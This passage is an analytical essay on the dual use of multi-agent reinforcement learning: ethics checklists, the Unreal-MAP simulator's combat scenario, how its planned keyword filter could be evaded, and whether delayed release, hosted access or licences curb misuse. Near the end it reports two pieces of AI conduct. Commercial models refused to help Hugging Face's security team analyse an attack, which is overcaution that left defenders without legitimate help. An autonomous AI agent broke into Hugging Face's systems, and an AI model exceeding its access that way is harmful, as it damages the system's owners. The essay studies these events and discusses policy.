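| Paper | Answer given | Reason, harm or safeguard named |
|---|---|---|
| ***An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)** | Safeguards are irrelevant | The work is mainly theoretical |
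| ***Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025)** | Safeguards are not needed | It releases no models or datasets with dual-use concerns |
| ***Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025)** | There are no possible risks | The work is about trustworthy MARL |
| ***Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026)** | No harmful application, followed by two examples of one | Tracking and autonomous weapons |
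| ***Unreal-MAP* (2025)** | No surveillance use, but a risk of military training | Planned keyword detection and approval by an ethics board |

The first four answers come from conference checklists, and the fifth comes from an ethics appendix. The two answers about safeguards cover only released data and models, so "not applicable" does not mean "harmless" in either one.

Two of the five papers mention a military use. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all MARL papers that do so would run from about 5% to 85%. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take around 100 randomly chosen papers. Such a study should also record whether each paper's introduction mentions drones, cameras or combat, because failing to discuss misuse matters more in a paper about pursuit than in one about convergence.

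### A checklist for dual use

None of the three general conferences requires a dual-use checklist. Kaffee and colleagues proposed one for natural language processing research in 2023 because they found that existing ethics checklists, including NeurIPS's, did not cover dual use.

Kaffee and colleagues built it from their survey of language researchers, who listed the harms that could follow from their own tasks. They kept the harms that applied to a wide range of work. They left out crime, for example, because it was too broad, and plagiarism because it concerned only some kinds of research.

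The result has eight questions. One is whether authors have explained the intended use of what they created. Four are whether anyone can use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether the authors used their institution's resources to limit misuse, whether they had ethics training that covered it, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it.

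Kaffee and colleagues kept the list short partly because experience in medicine suggests that simple checklists reduce human error best. The comparison with medicine is limited because no one can count the possible uses of an algorithm the way a surgical team counts its instruments. The four questions about harm also begin with "can", and the answer is yes for almost any general tool. An army can use a spreadsheet as well as QMIX, for example, and a question about uplift and who would gain from it would distinguish between them better.

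Answers to the questions on prevention depend heavily on the researcher's institution. Only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about the support they received, and 14% had no access to support on dual use. A researcher at a university without a suitable board would have to answer no to the last question, and could do little about it.

Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a way to start a conversation and acknowledge criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from a system's creator. Some researchers object to the whole exercise, including one survey respondent who wrote, "Please don't ruin science."

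### Unreal-MAP and its missile cars

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this checklist for *Unreal-MAP*, a MARL simulator. Most of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Automation also produced the two air-combat methods. This shared affiliation is not evidence that anyone has used Unreal-MAP for military work, and Liu and colleagues trained their jets in a different simulator.

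Unreal-MAP connects MARL algorithms to Unreal Engine, software for building realistic video games. Users can choose a map, the types of agent, what each agent observes and what earns a reward, mostly by editing a Python layer. Standard algorithms such as QMIX and MAPPO then run on the new task. All the components are open-source, and Hu and colleagues want the platform to speed up the use of MARL in the real world.

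Hu and colleagues answer no on surveillance and describe the platform as unrelated to it. This is hard to reconcile with the platform's features, since it can simulate a city full of buildings, agents with a limited field of view, and walls that hide one agent from another. Those are the main elements of a task in which cameras learn to follow people, and Lee and colleagues showed that robots can learn such a task entirely in simulation. Hu and colleagues also cite work on tracking with a swarm of drones among their opening examples of MARL's practical potential.

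They are more candid about military use. They write that their motivation, design and materials have nothing to do with military applications, but admit that others could use Unreal-MAP to train policies for military purposes. They urge users not to do this and ask the open-source community to regulate military material more strictly. They also plan to add keyword detection to block people who design military scenarios from using the platform's functions.

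One of the platform's example scenarios, Metal Clash, is a battle between two teams of missile cars, laser cars and support drones. Missile cars can attack any unit, laser cars can attack only ground units, and support drones can attack or repair allies. A team gets a reward of 0.1 for each enemy machine destroyed and a penalty of 0.05 for each of its own destroyed, so it breaks even on these rewards if it loses two machines for every one it destroys. The largest version has 100 machines on each side.

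Metal Clash is a game, and a policy trained on it would be useless for controlling an actual missile launcher. The machines have health points, as in StarCraft, and nothing in Hu and colleagues' paper suggests that the missile cars model a real weapon. But the scenario shows users how to set up a battle between mixed teams of ground vehicles and drones, and how to reward destruction. Somebody with better models of real machines could replace the toy ones and keep much of the structure.

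Hu and colleagues also ran a limited test of the platform outside simulation. They trained policies in a virtual copy of their laboratory, then ran them on real ground vehicles and drones. The task was to occupy landmarks and involved no weapons. A motion-capture system tracked the position of every object, and the simulator kept running to process this data and relay commands. The test is weak evidence that the policies would work on a battlefield, which has no such tracking system, but better evidence that the platform can save engineering work for anyone who has machines and a place to test them. Hu and colleagues plan to turn the link between the simulator and the machines into a ready-made toolkit.

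Keyword detection would have trouble even with Metal Clash. A filter for the word "missile" would block one of the platform's own agent types but miss the example task "metal_clash_5lc_5mc", in which "lc" stands for laser car and "mc" for missile car. A military user could evade the filter deliberately by calling a missile a "parcel" and a target a "customer". The policy would learn the same behaviour, because training uses the numbers, not the names.

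A filter might instead check the structure of a task, such as whether agents earn rewards for destroying others. It would be harder to evade by changing names, but it would also block StarCraft-style benchmarks and many games, which are much of what MARL researchers use a platform like this for.

A user with the source code could remove either filter by deleting the lines that perform the check and rebuilding the program. Even if the developers later made the check harder to remove, older copies without it could still circulate. Keyword detection would hardly hinder an army with its own programmers, but it might make a student stop and think, and it could show that a user who removed it knew about the developers' wishes.

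Hu and colleagues also report that their institution's ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it. If the board considered later uses, it went further than most such boards do. But their answer does not include the board's reasons or any conditions, so a reader cannot tell whether the board looked at Metal Clash, the laboratory test or the plan for keyword detection. Requiring a working filter before release would have been a useful condition.

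Their disclosure is still more informative than the other four in the table, because it names a military risk and proposes a response. Few readers may find it, though. The impact statement in the main paper calls the use of material from game developers "double-edged" and refers readers to an appendix for the ethical discussion, but does not mention military training. NeurIPS and ICLR do not require reviewers to read appendices, so a reviewer at either conference could follow all the rules and never see the admission.

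The filter would be much harder to avoid if Hu and colleagues ran the simulator on their own servers and let users submit tasks without giving them the code. But researchers would lose the ability to inspect and change every part of Unreal-MAP, which is one of its main attractions.

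## Whether withholding research reduces misuse

Impact statements warn about misuse without preventing it, and export controls mostly exempt published research, so restraint is largely up to the researchers. They can delay a release, attach conditions, leave out details or publish nothing. Each of these choices slows civilian work, so it should prevent some misuse in return. The argument that it does has four premises:

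1. Publication gives uplift to people who want to cause harm.
2. Those people could not soon get the same thing elsewhere.
3. Defenders gain less from the publication than attackers do.
4. Somebody can enforce the restriction.

### How well the premises fit MARL

Most MARL papers offer little uplift, because the algorithm is a small part of a working weapon or tracking system. Researchers could measure this uplift. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained its open language model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models. The win rates in air-combat papers don't measure uplift, but a MARL group could set two teams of engineers the same simulated task, give only one of them the new method, and measure how much time it saves.

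Even air-combat simulators have many substitutes. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator that includes several American fighters and works with the multi-agent algorithm MAPPO. Tan is at China's Air Force Engineering University. The paper also lists three earlier open simulators, and *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) came with public code. A university that withheld another such simulator would delay hardly anyone. Verified data on real weapons remains scarce, and Sun and Tan call their own test of missile guidance a "qualitative sanity check".

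*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that researchers should not excuse publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a fair test, but it works best if the field can act together, and restraint at European universities would not bind an air force university in Xi'an.

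Whether defenders gain less than attackers from published research depends on how it is used. People in a monitored square gain almost nothing from a paper on tracking them, since they can't reasonably stop going outdoors. Armies, however, both attack and defend, and a country that fears an invasion may need swarm research more than the country planning one.

Enforcement is difficult because many trained policies are small enough to email and cheap to retrain. Something that only a few people hold, such as a private simulator containing classified measurements, is much easier to restrict.

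### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, if they can't understand the research, or if they need a lot of other resources to apply it. The same considerations apply to defenders, but they also need a solution that works and a way to spread it.

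Disclosing software flaws usually does more good than harm because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. Drones are even harder to defend against because they can approach any point of a large site from many directions. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing AI research brings less security benefit than publishing software flaws, and that it probably harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

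The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps to show why it exists. If an actor finds substitutes at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years, immediate publication adds

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

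to its expected capability after $t$ years. The exponential term is the chance that the actor would still have no substitute, and $q$ is how useful the research is to that actor. In this example with invented numbers, $t$ is one year and $q$ is the chance that the actor can put the research to use.

| Actor | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year | Can use the research | Gain from publication |
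|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small armed group** | 10 years | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| **Mid-sized military** | 2 years | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| **Major air force** | 6 months | 14% | 100% | 14% |

The mid-sized military gains about ten times as much as the armed group. If the researchers also released an easy-to-use tool that raised the armed group's chance of using the work to 60%, the group's gain would rise to 54%, the largest of the three.

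Defenders also need time to find substitutes for withheld research. A small company that protects hospitals from drones might need five years, so withholding the research could delay it more than it delays the air force. Commey shows that, in this model, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders. Even then, publication can be the worse choice if it enables enough casual misuse. Commey used illustrative numbers to model the release of general AI models, and nobody has estimated these rates for MARL.

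Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers deliberate misuse but not wider effects such as military instability. This omission matters for swarms because two rival armies that adopt the same published method may gain equally and still end up with border-defence systems that escalate against each other.

### Four things a group could publish

A new training algorithm usually adds little for attackers, who already have MAPPO and would still need a simulator, a reward function and machines. It also helps rescue services and traffic engineers, so publishing it is normally the better choice. The case for publishing is weaker for an exceptional insight, which would help capable militaries most because they have everything else they need and might not have found it themselves.

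A realistic combat simulator saves a lot of work, especially for a mid-sized military or a new defence company. It also lets outsiders test how a swarm behaves when its communication links fail or civilians appear. Most of the added risk comes from accurate data on particular radars and missiles, which civilian researchers rarely need. A research group could therefore publish the software with generic vehicles and withhold that data.

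**Trained policy weights**, the adjusted numbers that make up a learned policy, let a user skip the training. That matters much more for a large language model than for MARL, where Dantas and colleagues trained a pair of simulated fighters in about six hours. Withholding the weights while publishing the simulator, reward and code would stop few people. Weights can also work on systems they weren't trained for. Sun and Tan trained a policy on one type of fighter and flew it on four others in simulation without retraining, and it won 45.5% of fights on average once they had adapted the flight controllers. Published weights also help defenders, who can train a challenger against the policy, as Littman did, to find its weaknesses.

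A method for disrupting drone swarms could protect an airport or bring down a search team's drones. If it works on a civilian product, the disclosure practice used for software flaws fits fairly well: the researcher tells the manufacturer first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The manufacturer can send out a retrained policy as an update, though a weakness in the radio may require new hardware. If the method works on a hostile army's swarm, that army could learn from the publication what to repair, so defenders have good reason to keep the method secret. The researcher often can't know which swarms will share the weakness, so a confidential report to an aviation or security authority would be a sensible first step.

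### Between full release and secrecy

| Option | What it could stop | Who bears the burden | If a state builds its own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staged release** | Early misuse by people who can't reproduce the work | Researchers who have to wait | The state is not delayed, but others may gain time to prepare |
| **Controlled service** | Anonymous use, and further use after the host closes an account | The host, and users who need privacy or the source code | No effect |
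| **Licence forbidding military use** | Use by companies and universities that respect the terms | Developers who must enforce it, and civilian users with defence customers | No effect |
| **Omitted details** | Copying by people who can't fill the gaps | Researchers who want to check or extend the work | Little effect if its engineers can fill the gaps |

#### Staged release

The best-known test of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement. By then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues had built and released their own version, *OpenGPT-2*, at Brown University. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, replicated the model and planned to publish it, but decided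 against it after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

After delaying the full release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. The delay gave outside partners time to study the model, and one showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. The case also shows that a developer can persuade at least one person to hold back. But nobody knows how much misuse would have followed an immediate release, so the case doesn't show that the delay reduced it. Any protection would have been temporary, since by January 2026 the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality had fallen from $43,000 to about $73, according to the nanochat developer quoted in Willison (2026).

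In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Axios expected competitors to have similar models within 6 to 18 months (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later launched Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a version for general use that limits what users can do. Such a delay is more promising than it was for GPT-2 because programmers can fix the flaws in the meantime.

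A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and an adversary needs three months to find a substitute, so a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. There may be no protection to deploy against a MARL tracking method, but early access to a combat simulator could be useful to people who test counter-drone systems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose the early users, which would keep developers from picking only friendly ones.

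#### Controlled access

*Structured access* (2022) describes a middle way in which people use a system without receiving a copy. The developer controls who uses it and for what, and prevents users from changing or rebuilding it. The host of a MARL simulator could check users' identities, record which rewards they train on, and close accounts.

Hosted access is harder to enforce for drones than for chatbots. A chatbot can stay on the company's servers, but a drone that has to keep working under jamming must carry its policy on board. Once a user has downloaded the trained policy, the host can't take it back, so the service can control training but not later use. An army that already has a simulator also has no reason to let a foreign host watch its work.

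Hosted systems can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service, and the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

#### Licences that forbid military use

Some AI licences let anyone copy a model but prohibit certain uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) lists clauses against building or deploying weapons and against military surveillance. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found restrictions on use in 12.1% of the licences attached to models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, 2025). People who wrote licences with the team's online tool seldom chose the clauses on warfare, perhaps because most had text generators in mind.

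The clearest known breach involves a language model, Llama 2, which researchers used to build a military tool although Meta's terms forbid military use. Their institutions included two under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that Meta called this unauthorised but had few ways to enforce its terms. They could not confirm how capable the tool was, and its developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

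In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta's terms do not apply to those tools, and they would not apply to a Chinese swarm trained in a Chinese simulator.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as software spreads. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into the programs that use them. Among links from models whose licences restricted their use, only 0.4% led to a program with the same type of licence. This figure compares licences, so it doesn't measure how many people broke their terms. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting such breaches are "severely lacking".

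A MARL group may not be free to ban certain uses of its code. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) points out that some common open-source licences, such as version 3 of the GPL, don't allow such bans on code that builds on software they cover. Where a ban is possible, it could deter a company whose lawyers read the terms, but it would do little against a secret military laboratory. A few graduate students could also hardly afford to sue a defence contractor that ignored the ban.

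#### Leaving out details

Authors can publish an idea without the code, the exact reward or the data behind a simulator. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this to hinder less capable users most, although other researchers often fill the gaps and make the method easier to use. If an air-combat paper left out its reward, a skilled team could probably find a workable one by trial and error. Measurements of a real radar would be much harder to guess, so leaving those out would do more to prevent misuse.

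#### No test for MARL

No published study appears to have examined whether a restrictive licence or a delayed release changed how people misused MARL. The 2025 studies of licences count clauses, and the evidence on delay comes from language models. Researchers could start by pairing similar simulators, one with a ban on military use and one without, and counting the later papers from military institutions that use each. This would miss secret work, and militaries might avoid a simulator for other reasons, but it would test whether the ban affects people who publish.

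### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes only in research they can read. For example, because the formula is public, they can check Liu and colleagues' claim that the simulated jets rely on local observations. If the formula were secret, a buyer would have to rely on the developers' description.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused because the material contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. A similar problem could arise if an airport's security staff had to wait weeks for approval to use a restricted swarm simulator they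 needed to prepare for an attack.

Withholding research hurts large militaries the least, because they have their own engineers, simulators and aircraft. They can also read open research without publishing anything in return. If universities stopped publishing on swarms, the US Air Force would lose some useful ideas, while a human rights group investigating a drone attack would lose most of what it needs to work out how the drones could have chosen their targets.
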